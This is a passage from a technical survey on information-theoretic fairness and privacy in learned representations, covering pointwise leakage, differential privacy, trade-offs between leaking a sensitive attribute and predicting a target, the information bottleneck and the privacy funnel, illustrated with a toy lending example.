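so that an output which reveals a balanced S scores a full bit however seldom it appears. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring this measure, that rare but revealing outputs can make an average severely understate the risk.

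Zamani and colleagues brought a pointwise limit into fair representation in 2025, in place of the limit on mutual information. For every value z, they require the chi-squared distance between the odds of S after seeing z and the odds before to be small:

Σ_s (p(s|z) − p(s))² / p(s) ≤ ε².

For a balanced yes-or-no S, this means that the probability of S = 1 given any value of Z must stay between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. The gap is then at most ε for every vendor, and I(Z;S) is at most 1 − h((1 + ε)/2). The pointwise limit therefore implies the average one, but the average limit does not imply the pointwise one. The pointwise limit also makes the optimisation easier, because the information terms are approximately squared distances when ε is small. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint*, by the same three researchers, adds this pointwise limit to equalized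 odds.

*Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints* (2026) lets the threshold differ between outputs. In a clinical study, an output suggesting that a patient has a disease may do far more harm than one suggesting the patient does not, so it gets a stricter threshold, possibly zero.

Differential privacy is stricter still. Its local version, which applies to one person's data at a time, requires that no output be more than e^ε times as likely under one input value as under another. Applied to S alone, it rules out name-and-shame, because an output that reveals S = 1 has probability zero under S = 0.

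The two encoders compare as follows.

| | Leakage spread evenly | S revealed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Largest parity gap | 11.8 points | 1 point |
| Best accuracy in guessing S | 55.9% | 50.5% |
| Maximal leakage | 0.16 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Highest pointwise maximal leakage | 0.16 bits | 1 bit |
| Highest chi-squared distance | 0.014 | 1 |
| Highest ratio between groups in the probability of an output | 1.27 | unlimited |

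Which encoder is worse depends on the purpose. If the lender cares about approval rates, the spread-out leak is much worse, and the average is reasonable to control. If it has promised its customers confidentiality, exposing 10,000 people is a serious breach, and the pointwise limits are the right ones to use. The objection is therefore strong for privacy but fairly weak for statistical parity. It applies only to small positive values, because when mutual information is exactly zero, p(s|z) = p(s) for every z that can occur, and all of these measures are zero.

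If the pointwise limit exempts outputs whose total probability is at most δ, later processing can break the guarantee. Saeidian and colleagues show this with a secret that has four equally likely values. Five-sixths of the time the output leaks 0.26 bits, and the rest of the time, which the exemption covers, it reveals the secret completely. Merging each revealing output with half of the ordinary ones produces two outputs that each leak 0.42 bits, so every output now exceeds the limit. Saeidian and colleagues fix this by limiting the leakage of every sufficiently probable set of outputs, including the sets that later processing can create.

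### Recipients who hold other data

All the guarantees so far assume that the recipient has only Z. They can fail when the recipient has other information, as with the clerk's two columns, and this can happen with ordinary data too. Suppose the encoder replaces each applicant's income with its rank among applicants of the same sex. Ranks are spread evenly in both groups, so Z is independent of S. Suppose also that the median income is 40,000 for men and 30,000 for women. A vendor who sees a middle rank, and knows from another source that the applicant earns 30,000, can conclude that the applicant is a woman. If some men also earn 30,000, neither the rank nor the income alone reveals the applicant's sex.

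Let W be the recipient's other data. By the chain rule, the recipient's total information about S is I(W;S) + I(Z;S|W), and the second term is what Z adds. A small I(Z;S) puts no limit on it in general. It does so in one special case, when W and Z are related only through S, that is, when I(Z;W|S) = 0. Then

I(Z;S|W) ≤ I(Z;S,W) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;W|S) = I(Z;S).

The income example violates this condition, because rank and income are closely related within each sex. Most outside data about a loan applicant would violate it too, since they describe the same person as the form does.

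One reply is to include W in the measure, as Issa and colleagues and Saeidian and colleagues do with conditional versions of their leakage measures. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone go further with a measure that includes the attacker's beliefs, which may come from social networks and forums and may be wrong or out of date. But the lender then has to know what recipients hold, and it usually doesn't.

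Local differential privacy avoids that requirement if it covers the whole input X and not just S. The reason is a theorem of Issa and colleagues, used in *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026), that the local guarantee is equivalent to a limit on pointwise maximal leakage under every possible distribution of X. Outside data about a person only change the distribution of X from the recipient's point of view, so a limit that holds for all distributions still holds (provided the encoder's random numbers stay secret). This argument fails if the limit covers only S, and the income ranks would satisfy that weaker limit perfectly.

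To meet this limit, the encoder must blur everything about X, useful or not. Practical systems have sometimes set the limit too loosely to require much blurring. Saeidian and colleagues cite a report by Tang and colleagues that Apple's total budget could reach ε = 16 per day, which allows an output to be almost nine million times as likely under one input as under another. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* proposes to require the limit only for a restricted set of distributions, excluding very lopsided ones. That permits more useful outputs, but the guarantee may not hold against a recipient whose outside data make someone's attributes nearly certain.

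Dwork and Naor proved that any useful release can disclose something private to a recipient with the right prior knowledge. For example, someone who knows that a man is two inches shorter than average learns his height from any publication that gives the average, even if the man isn't in the data. Differential privacy therefore offers a weaker guarantee, that taking part will not add much to a person's risk. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025), by Saeidian and colleagues, argues that a stronger guarantee is possible. It proposes disclosing features with low entropy and hiding those with high entropy, and it proves that meaningful limits on what a recipient can infer are then possible. This does little for the lender, though, because a person's sex has at most 1 bit of entropy and would probably be among the disclosed features.

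### Information that is hard to extract

Mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. Suppose the encoder attaches each applicant's sex to Z in encrypted form, together with the public key. The ciphertext and key determine the applicant's sex, since one could in principle try every possible way of producing the ciphertext. The leakage is therefore a full bit, even though no vendor could do better than guess in any reasonable time if the encryption is sound. Cryptographers have long accepted this kind of security. Goldwasser and Micali's definition of semantic security requires only that an attacker with limited computing time gain a negligible advantage.

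So a representation can fail the criterion even though it is harmless in practice, and an encoder trained to satisfy the criterion may discard useful information to remove traces of S that nobody could have read. Defenders reply that the alternative requires guessing how capable recipients will be. Gupta and colleagues make this objection to adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict S and the encoder is trained to prevent it. They argue that a more powerful predictor may later find information about S that the first one missed.

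Zheng and Li tested an attack that can find information about S that a simpler attack misses. The attacker first trains a separate encoder, on other data, to bring out S as clearly as possible. The attacker then trains a network to convert the protected Z into what that encoder would have produced for the same person, and predicts S from the result. By the data processing inequality, the conversion can't add information about S. Yet Zheng and Li report that, on deterministic representations, this attack usually predicts S better than an attack on Z itself, so Z already contained information that the direct attack couldn't use. Some later work measures only the information that a limited class of predictors can use. This fits practical threats better but gives no protection against a predictor outside the class.

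## What independence costs when the attribute and the target are related

If men and women repay at different rates, a representation that predicts repayment perfectly also carries some information about sex. A lender that wants a representation with no information about sex must therefore give up some information about repayment. For binary repayment (Y) and sex (S), Zhao and colleagues worked out how much information about repayment the lender must give up, and how little information about sex the representation can carry if the lender keeps everything about repayment.

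### The information plane

A good representation Z has high I(Z;Y), its mutual information with the target Y, and low I(Z;S), its leakage about the attribute S. The information plane shows each representation as a point, with I(Z;Y) on the horizontal axis and leakage on the vertical axis. The data processing inequality keeps all the points inside a rectangle of width H(Y) and height H(S). A constant representation is at the bottom left, and one that passes on the whole input is at the top right. The ideal is the bottom right corner, but no encoder can reach it if Y and S are related.

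The points that encoders can reach form a convex region, so if two points are reachable, every point on the line segment between them is too. The lender can reach a point between them by tossing a biased coin for each applicant, using the result to choose between the two encoders, and including the result in Z. Both information terms are then averages of the two encoders' values, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

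The useful part of the boundary runs between two end points.

- With zero leakage, Z can keep at most H(Y) − ΔH(S) bits about Y, where Δ is the difference between the two groups in P(Y=1).
- If Z keeps all the information about Y, it leaks at least I(S;Y) bits.

In the toy lender example, Δ is 0.4 and both entropies are 1 bit. The end points are therefore a representation that keeps 0.6 bits of information about Y and leaks none about S, and one that keeps 1 bit about Y and leaks 0.119 bits about S. Both results assume that X determines Y and S.

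The second result has a short proof. If Z keeps all the information about Y, then Y can be computed from Z, so Z contains at least as much information about S as Y does. Setting Z = Y attains this minimum.

### Why zero leakage costs ΔH(S)

Zhao and colleagues prove the first result with an auxiliary random variable, but there is a shorter proof from the concavity of entropy: the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. Take one value z. Among the people who have it, let a be the repayment rate in the group with S = 0 and b the rate in the group with S = 1, and suppose that b is at least a. Because Z is independent of S, the share of these people with S = 1 is the same as in the whole population, π. Their joint repayment rate is

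(1 − π)a + πb = a × 1 + (b − a) × π + (1 − b) × 0.

The right side is an average of the three numbers 1, π and 0, with weights a, b − a and 1 − b. The binary entropy h is zero at 1 and at 0, so concavity gives

H(Y|Z=z) ≥ (b − a) h(π) = (b − a) H(S).

If a is the larger rate, the same holds with a − b. We now average over all values of z. Z has the same distribution in both groups, so a averages to the first group's overall repayment rate and b to the second group's. The average size of the difference is at least the difference between the averages, which is Δ. Hence H(Y|Z) ≥ ΔH(S), which is the stated limit.

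The loss depends on the sizes of the groups as well as the gap between them. If one group makes up 1% of applicants, H(S) is only 0.081 bits, and the loss from the same gap of 0.4 is 0.032 bits instead of 0.4 bits. Zhao and colleagues explain that a classifier can then achieve invariance by making its errors on the smaller group. The loss is small on average but large for the people in that group.

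### A representation that reaches the limit

An encoder with three outputs reaches 0.6 bits at the toy lender. It sorts each group as follows.

| | High (30%) | Middle (40%) | Low (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | all repay | all default | all default |
| S = 1 | all repay | all repay | all default |

In the group with S = 0, the encoder gives every repayer the high value, a random four in seven defaulters the middle value, and the other defaulters the low value. In the other group, it gives every defaulter the low value, a random four in seven repayers the middle value, and the other repayers the high value. Each value is equally common in the two groups, so the leakage is zero. The high and low values determine Y, while the middle value leaves one bit of uncertainty, so Z keeps 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits of information about Y. A vendor can correctly predict Y for everyone with a high or low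 value and for half of the rest, which gives 80% accuracy.

The vendor's policy for the middle value determines which group the errors fall on. If it lends to these people, it makes no mistakes in the group with S = 1, but 40% of the other group get a loan and default. If it refuses them, 40% of the group with S = 1 are refused a loan they would have repaid. In general, a group's rate of positive decisions can differ from its rate of positive outcomes by at most its error rate, so if the two groups have equal decision rates and their outcome rates differ by Δ, their error rates must add up to at least Δ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower bound of this type on the joint error. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) concludes that at least one group has an error rate of Δ/2 or more. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues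 (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that all the errors may fall on one group.

The encoder also treats people with the same outcome differently depending on S. Every repayer with S = 0 gets the high value, but only 43% of repayers with S = 1 do. Some such difference is unavoidable because, when base rates differ, a representation that satisfies both independence and equalized odds carries no information about Y. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) also proves this result.

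The encoder needs access to S to build this representation. Suppose the lender deletes the S box, leaving only Y on the toy form. Any Z computed from the form then satisfies equalized odds, so the same result applies. The most information Z can keep with zero leakage falls from 0.6 bits to zero. The upper limit still holds when X does not determine S, but here it is far above what the encoder can achieve.

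### What a little leakage buys

The lender can keep more information about Y by shrinking the middle value. Let w be its probability in each group, and let the encoder move the people who leave it to the value that matches their Y. Z then keeps 1 − w bits. Of the people with the high value, a fraction 0.3/(1 − w) have S = 0, and the low value is the mirror image, so the leakage is

(1 − w) (1 − h(0.3/(1 − w))).

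| w | Kept about Y | Leakage | Best accuracy | Largest parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.119 bits | 100% | 40 points |
| 0.2 | 0.8 bits | 0.036 bits | 90% | 20 points |
| 0.3 | 0.7 bits | 0.010 bits | 85% | 10 points |
| 0.4 | 0.6 bits | 0 | 80% | 0 |

Giving up the first 0.2 bits of information about the target removes more than two thirds of the leakage, while giving up the last 0.1 bits removes only 0.01 bits of it. A lender that can tolerate 0.01 bits of leakage can therefore keep 0.1 bits more about the target than one that allows none. The representations in the table also leak less than choosing at random between the two end points, which would leak 0.059 bits when 0.8 bits are kept.

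No encoder can do better on this form. For a given w, set t = 0.3/(1 − w) and k = 1 + log₂(1 − t), which is never negative here. For any value z, let s be P(S=1|z) and y be P(Y=1|z). Then

k h(y) − h(s) ≥ log₂(1 − t) P(S=Y|z) + log₂(t) P(S≠Y|z),

with equality at the high, middle and low values. (It is enough to check y = 0, y = s and y = 1, because between these points the left side is concave in y and the largest possible right side is linear.) Averaged over z, the right side depends only on the population, and the left side becomes k H(Y|Z) − H(S|Z). An encoder that keeps at least as much about Y as the three-value one must therefore leak at least as much about S.

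For classification in general, Zhao and colleagues show only that the region extends at least as far as the straight line between the end points. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, give upper and lower bounds for an encoder that may leak at most ε bits about S and keep at most r bits about X. They too find that allowing some leakage can increase the information kept about the task.

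### A test for wasteful representations

Since every point on the straight line is reachable, a representation on the wrong side of it is certainly not the best available. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a test. Z is suboptimal if

I(Z;S)/I(S;Y) + H(Y|Z)/(ΔH(S)) > 1.

If the lender deletes the S box and then flips each Y entry with probability 0.1, the resulting Z leaks 0.075 bits and keeps 0.531 bits, so the sum is 0.63 + 1.17 = 1.8. The three-value encoder with w = 0.1 leaks slightly less (0.074 bits), keeps 0.9 bits, and raises the best accuracy from 90% to 95%. But passing the test proves little, because the coin toss between the two end points scores exactly 1 and the table shows that it is also wasteful.

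Zhao and colleagues applied the test to the Adult dataset, census records from 1994 in which Y is whether someone earned at least $50,000 and S is sex. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much. In theory, a representation with zero leakage could keep 0.628 bits about income. An ordinary neural network kept 0.216 bits about income and leaked 0.092 bits about sex, while one trained against an adversary kept 0.202 and leaked 0.068. Two simpler methods kept less about income and leaked more about sex than either network, and all four methods failed the test.

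This verdict depends heavily on the assumption that X determines Y. Census answers do not fully determine a person's income, and the ordinary network kept only 0.216 bits even without a constraint on what it could keep. On these data, any representation that keeps less than 0.628 bits fails the test, even if it leaks nothing. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from the limits of the census answers rather than from the methods. A fairer test would replace H(Y) with an estimate of how much information the answers contain about income.

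### When the target is a number

If Y is a number, such as a grade average, Zhao and colleagues measure what Z keeps by the variance of E[Y|Z], the best prediction of Y from Z. They measure leakage by the variance of E[S|Z]. When that is zero, Z can explain at most

Var(Y) (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between Y and S. A short proof uses ordinary linear regression. Write Y as βS + R, where R is the part of Y that is uncorrelated with S and has variance Var(Y)(1 − ρ²). If the best prediction of S is the same for every z, then E[Y|Z] varies only through E[R|Z], which can't vary more than R itself. When the variables are jointly Gaussian, R is also independent of S, so Z = R reaches the limit. At the other end point, a Z that keeps all of Y must explain at least a share ρ² of the variance of S.

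For regression they also found the curve between the end points. If Z may explain a share α of the variance of S, with α at most ρ², it can explain at most a share

(|ρ|√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))²

of the variance of Y. (This is a rearrangement of their formula.) With ρ = 0.4 the limit is 84% at zero leakage, 91% if Z may explain 1% of S, and 100% at 16%. As in the table, the first bit of tolerance buys the most.

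The curve is exact for Gaussian data but can be too high for other data. In the toy example, with Y and S coded as 0 and 1, ρ is also 0.4, so the regression limit is 84%. The true limit is 60%, which follows from the concavity argument with the variance p(1 − p) in place of the entropy. Zero variance of E[S|Z] is also a weaker requirement than independence when S takes many values, because the spread of S may still depend on Z.

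Zhao and colleagues left open the mixed case, where one variable is continuous and the other is not. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti cover it in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), which gives a near-optimal closed-form solution for encoders built from kernel functions. They replace mutual information with a measure based on covariances between Z and functions of S. This measure detects every kind of dependence only if Z is approximately normal, which they argue it usually is when a few numbers summarise a large dataset.

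### The cost of equalized odds

Equalized odds loses no information about repayment, Y, when the form, X, determines it, because Z = Y satisfies the criterion. It loses information only when the form predicts Y imperfectly. Suppose the toy form contains S and a credit signal C that matches Y 75% of the time in both groups. C alone carries 0.189 bits about Y, and C and S together carry 0.278 bits, because the group's base rate helps to interpret the signal.

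Xu proved that the extra 0.089 bits cannot be obtained in such a case. If the other inputs are independent of S given Y, and every combination of Y and S can occur, then no prediction that satisfies equalized odds exactly, so that I(Z;S|Y) = 0, can carry more information about Y than the best prediction that ignores S. Xu also described the frontier between I(Z;Y) and I(Z;S|Y). Choosing at random between at most two deterministic predictors, and revealing which was chosen, gets arbitrarily close to any point on it. The frontier is therefore concave, so each equal reduction in the violation lowers I(Z;Y) by at least as much as the one before. On a bank dataset, Xu found that I(Z;Y) fell steeply just before the violation reached zero, while a very small violation allowed almost the full I(Z;Y).

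Parikh and colleagues compared the effects of enforcing independence and equalized odds on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the tabular data they used fair normalizing flows, because most well-known methods had failed to remove the information about the attribute. They suspect that this failure also explains why earlier studies reported good results from removal. Enforcing independence lowered the AUC for the target from 0.89 to 0.79 on the Adult dataset and from 0.90 to 0.71 on the Dutch dataset, while enforcing equalized odds lowered it only to 0.86 and 0.89. Independence also widened the equalized-odds gap, from 0.28 to 0.40 on Adult and from 0.05 to 0.31 on Dutch. On a dataset about crime in US communities, enforcing equalized odds left the AUC at 0.85 but widened the gap it was meant to close, from 0.20 to 0.28.

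They also show that independence may stop holding if base rates change after training, whereas equalized odds continues to hold as long as people with the same Y and S still look the same. Suppose the repayment rate in the toy group with S = 0 rises from 30% to 50%. The three-value encoder now gives the high value to 50% of that group and still to 30% of the other, so a vendor who lends only to people with the high value has a parity gap of 20 points. The leakage has risen from zero to 0.03 bits, although the encoder has not changed.

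### Whether removal can improve accuracy

Some researchers remove S in the hope of a more accurate model, rather than for parity or privacy. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that removal can't be both effective and harmless when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. They call removal effective if ordinary training would have produced a representation that leaks S, and removal brings the leakage to zero. They call it harmless if, on the test data, Z has as much information about Y as X has.

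Their proof uses causal diagrams, but its main argument is short. If Z is harmless, then P(Y=1|Z) equals P(Y=1|X) for every person, so Z determines P(Y=1|X). Jones and colleagues assume that ordinary training keeps only what is relevant to Y, so its representation contains nothing beyond P(Y=1|X). By the data processing inequality, the ordinary representation then leaks no more than Z does, so if Z leaks nothing, the ordinary representation already leaks nothing.

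The assumption about ordinary training is the weak point, because a real network may well keep information about sex that has no bearing on Y. Removing that information can be harmless and would help with privacy, but it would not give the classifier any information it lacked before. The conclusion about accuracy therefore holds in the ideal case of unlimited data, the case the theorem covers.

Jones and colleagues tested this by training 660 models on medical images, across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. When test and training data matched, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lower for both groups in every combination. It reduced accuracy most where the groups were hardest to distinguish from the images alone, perhaps because the traces of S were then hard to separate from signs of disease.

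Removing information about S is easier to justify when the training data contain a bias that will be absent in use. Relying on S can then improve predictions in training but cause errors later, so removing it may help. Jones and colleagues created such biases by dropping cases, corrupting images or corrupting labels in one group, and then tested on unaltered data. Removal improved accuracy for the affected group only when the images were corrupted and the groups were easy to tell apart. It gave little benefit with the other two biases, and it made accuracy substantially worse for both groups when they were hard to tell apart.

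The credit signal C suggests why independence works badly when base rates differ, even temporarily. C is equally reliable in both groups, so a lender should use it if the gap in repayment is about to vanish. But in the training data C leaks 0.029 bits about S, only because it predicts Y, and a penalty on leakage would push the encoder to blur it. Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting the training examples so that the base rates match. Δ is then zero in the weighted data, and independence there does not rule out Z = Y. This may help with transfer, but it doesn't protect privacy, because Z = Y still leaks as much as before in the real population.

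### Data from several sources

In domain adaptation, S is the source of the data, and often only one source has labels. The usual method is to train for accuracy on that source while making Z independent of S. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that a classifier can be perfectly accurate on the labeled source, with Z exactly independent of S, and still fail on the other source.

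In their example, inputs from the labelled source are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those in the upper half are positive. Inputs from the other source are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those in the lower half are positive. A single rule that labels inputs positive only between −½ and 1½ classifies both sources perfectly. An encoder that adds 1 to the first set and subtracts 1 from the second spreads both evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so Z is independent of the source. But every value of Z is now positive in one source and negative in the other, so any classifier's error rates on the two sources add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the labelled source is wrong about every input from the other.

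The base rate is 50% in both sources, so Δ is zero and a perfect independent representation exists. But training can't distinguish it from the disastrous one without labels from the second source. The best encoder loses the limit, ΔH(S), and an encoder trained without those labels may lose far more.

When base rates do differ, even the best encoder has to make errors. For error rates e₁ and e₂ in the two sources, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that

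e₁ + e₂ ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(Z))²,

provided d(Y) is at least d(Z). Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sources' distributions of a variable. Its square is the mutual information between that variable and the source when both sources are equally common. With base rates of 30% and 70% and perfect alignment, the bound is only 0.059, whereas the simpler argument from decision rates gives 0.4. Their bound is thus correct but very loose in this case, and they acknowledge that it isn't always tight.

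They also trained a standard adversarial method to transfer between three collections of handwritten and photographed digits whose digit frequencies differ. In the four transfers they plot, accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose within ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the labelled one kept improving. This fits the theory, although other effects of long training could produce the same pattern. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the usual method "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ, and proposes matching the sources within each class instead. This is equalized odds with the source as S, and it is harder to achieve when one source has no labels.

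The information limit applies directly when several labelled sources are available and the aim is a model for new ones. Zhao and colleagues show that the loss of any classifier on an independent Z, averaged over the sources in proportion to their size, is at least ΔH(S), and they note that similar limits hold for more than two sources. The three-value construction also extends to more sources. Suppose three hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 10%, 20% and 60% of their patients are ill. An encoder can use four values with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 in every hospital. Patients with the first value are all ill, those with the second are ill at the two hospitals with the higher rates, those with the third are ill only at the last hospital, and those with the fourth are all healthy. The second and third values each leave 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the illness, so Z keeps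 0.881 − 0.5 × 0.918 = 0.422 bits. The concavity argument extends too, and it shows that no representation independent of the hospital can keep more. A model trained this way therefore loses more than half of the information about the illness even at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

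## The information bottleneck and the problems derived from it

Someone who knows the exact probabilities of a four-row form can build the best encoder for it by hand. With a real form, the lender has to specify an objective and use an optimiser to search for an encoder. Most such objectives derive from the information bottleneck, a compression problem that involves no sensitive attribute.

### Compressing X while keeping Y

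Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from a gap in the theory of lossy compression. That theory finds the shortest code whose average error stays below a limit, but someone has to choose the measure of error first, and the choice settles which features of the signal survive. For speech, nobody knows the right measure. A transcript is often available, however, and it needs far fewer bits than the sound. One can therefore ask for a code that keeps the information about the transcript and as little else as possible. With Y as the transcript, the problem is

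minimise I(Z;X) subject to I(Z;Y) ≥ β,

where the search runs over all encoders p(z|x).

Replacing the limit with a weighted term gives the penalised form, I(Z;X) − λ I(Z;Y). Tishby and colleagues prove that its solutions satisfy three equations:

p(z|x) = p(z) 2^(−λ D(x,z)) / N(x),

p(z) = Σ_x p(x) p(z|x),

p(y|z) = Σ_x p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) / p(z).

Here D(x,z) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(y|x) from p(y|z), and N(x) makes the probabilities for each x sum to 1. The divergence follows from the derivation and was not chosen in advance as the measure of error. The encoder sends x to z more often if z is common and if z implies nearly the same probabilities for Y as x does. Both of these depend in turn on the encoder, so one solves the equations by starting from a guess and cycling through them until nothing changes. At λ = 0 the best Z is a constant, and as λ grows Z keeps finer distinctions.

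The encoder equation depends on the input x only through p(y|x), which also determines the scaling factor N(x). A bottleneck encoder therefore treats two applicants alike if their forms imply the same chance of repayment. On the toy form, where X reveals Y, the output depends on Y alone, so the encoder drops the S column even though the objective doesn't explicitly require it.

### Whether compression alone removes S

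Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, prove that compression limits leakage under one condition. They call a variable a nuisance if it affects the input but is independent of the target, like the lighting in a photograph when the task is to name the object. Let S be a nuisance, and let Z keep everything that X holds about Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). (They call such a Z sufficient for Y, which is a different requirement from the fairness condition of the same name.) Then

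I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The proof is short. The encoder sees only X, so Z can't hold more information about the pair (Y, S) than about X. With the chain rule, this gives

I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) = I(Z;Y,S) ≤ I(Z;X).

Because Y and S are independent, H(Y|S) = H(Y), and so

I(Z;Y|S) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,S) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y).

The inequality holds because knowing S as well as Z can only lower the uncertainty about Y. Substituting I(X;Y) for I(Z;Y) gives the result.

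Suppose both groups at the toy lender have a 50% repayment rate. Passing on the whole form gives I(Z;X) = 2 bits, so the upper bound on leakage is 1 bit, and the form leaks exactly that much. Passing on Y alone reduces both the bound and the leakage to zero.

The ceiling applies to every nuisance at once, so nobody has to name or record S. But it can be far too high for a particular S. Suppose the form holds S and the credit signal C, which matches Y 75% of the time, and S is independent of both. Z = C keeps all the information about Y and leaks none about S, but the ceiling is 0.811 bits, because I(Z;X) is 1 bit and I(X;Y) is only 0.189. Achille and Soatto show that some nuisance always comes within H(Y|X) of the ceiling, and they treat that gap as negligible because inputs usually determine their labels, which is reasonable for photographs of objects but not for loans.

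They also trained a classifier to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities, at several strengths of compression, and then trained a generator to rebuild the photographs from the representation. As compression increased, backgrounds and hair styles in the rebuilt images became more random, while hair colour, sex and expression survived. Sex was one of the 40 labels, so the representation had to retain it for the classifier to predict it.

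When S and Y are related, the proof breaks at the step H(Y|S) = H(Y). In general H(Y|S) = H(Y) − I(S;Y), and the same argument gives only

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) + I(S;Y).

With the toy lender's usual repayment rates of 30% and 70%, Z = Y has I(Z;X) = I(X;Y) = 1 bit. Z leaks 0.119 bits, which equals the corrected ceiling, whereas the original ceiling would be zero. Compressing Z further would discard information about repayment.

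Compression can even work against the removal of S. Suppose the lender accepts 0.6 bits of information about repayment. The encoders with the lowest I(Z;X) then carry 0.6 bits about X, and they all leak information about S because their output depends on Y alone. One such encoder outputs Y for a random 60% of applicants and a blank for the rest, and it leaks 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.071 bits. The three-value encoder described earlier also keeps 0.6 bits about repayment and leaks nothing, but a search for the lowest I(Z;X) would reject it because its output depends on sex as well as Y, which raises I(Z;X) to 0.881 bits.

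### The privacy funnel

The obvious remedy is to minimise the leakage itself. On its own this fails, because a constant Z already has zero leakage. The objective also has to require Z to keep something. When nobody knows what the recipient will want to predict, the natural choice is information about X as a whole:

minimise I(Z;S) subject to I(Z;X) ≥ β.

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) named this problem the privacy funnel in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*. In their setting, a user shares data with an analyst in return for a service, but the analyst may also use the data to infer things the user wants to keep private. They score the analyst's reconstruction of X by logarithmic loss, whose lowest possible average is H(X|Z). Since H(X) is fixed, capping this loss is equivalent to setting a minimum for I(Z;X).

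*Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel, 2024) reverses the problem, keeping as much information about X as possible while limiting leakage to I(Z;S) ≤ ε. It applies this method to face recognition by training a privacy module on the output of a frozen, pretrained recognition network.

Makhdoumi and colleagues describe the bottleneck as the "opposite optimization" to the funnel. With S in place of Y, the bottleneck minimises I(Z;X) while keeping I(Z;S) above a set level, so its solutions keep as much information about S as possible in few bits about X. The funnel requires many bits about X and few about S.

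### Two edges of one region

Each encoder can be plotted as a point, with I(Z;X) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;S) on the vertical axis. Hsu, Asoodeh and colleagues (2018) show in *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems* that the reachable points form a convex region. The upper edge shows the most that Z can leak about S for a given I(Z;X), and finding it is the bottleneck problem with S as the relevant variable. The lower edge shows the least that Z can leak, and finding it is the funnel problem.

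An identity limits how low the lower edge can go. Applying the chain rule to the pair (X, S) in both orders gives

I(Z;X,S) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;S|X) = I(Z;X),

I(Z;X,S) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S),

where I(Z;S|X) is zero because the encoder sees only X. Therefore

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S).

Leakage is the information that Z holds about X, minus the part that would be new to someone who knew S. That part can't exceed H(X|S), so leakage is at least I(Z;X) − H(X|S). Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, give this lower bound and an upper bound, which is the smaller of I(Z;X) and I(X;S).

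On the toy form, H(X|S) is 0.881 bits, and encoders reach both limits throughout the range. The region is a parallelogram whose corners are a constant at (0, 0), S alone at (1, 1), the whole form at (1.881, 1) and the three-value encoder at (0.881, 0). Two encoders that each keep 1 bit about X can therefore leak very different amounts. Z = S, on the upper edge, leaks 1 bit, while Z = Y, on the lower edge, leaks 0.119 bits. Makhdoumi and colleagues traced both edges approximately for the 1994 census data, with age and income as S and age, sex and education as X, to show how much a negligent design could leak.

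The region is a parallelogram whenever the form reveals S. The encoder can then put the possible forms in some fixed order and replace each form by its rank within the applicant's own group, breaking ties at random. Like the income ranks described earlier, these ranks leak nothing. Rank and group together determine the form, so Z keeps H(X|S) bits about X, the most that zero leakage allows. (The three-value encoder is a coarse version of such a ranking, with repayers ahead of defaulters.)

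Deleting the S box makes the region very narrow, because the form then contains only 0.119 bits about S. An encoder that outputs either Y or a blank leaks 0.119 bits about S for each bit it keeps about Y, and no encoder whose only input is Y leaks less per bit. Flipping 10% of the Y entries instead leaks 0.14 bits about S for each bit kept about Y.

If X has m possible values, a bottleneck encoder never needs more than m output values, but a funnel encoder may need m + 1. Asoodeh and Calmon also note that encoding many independent records together has no benefit in the bottleneck, whereas in the funnel it can reduce the leakage per record.

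### When Z can leak nothing and still keep something

The lower edge may run along the bottom for a while, as it does up to 0.881 bits on the toy form, or it may rise at once. Which of these happens depends on the distributions p(s|x), one for each possible input x. Zero leakage is compatible with keeping some information about X exactly when these distributions, treated as vectors, are linearly dependent. (Asoodeh and Calmon print "linearly independent" in their theorem, which must be a slip, since they go on to conclude that the condition holds whenever X has more possible values than S.)

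To see why, note that zero leakage requires every value z to leave the odds of S unchanged:

Σ_x p(s|x) [p(x|z) − p(x)] = 0 for every s.

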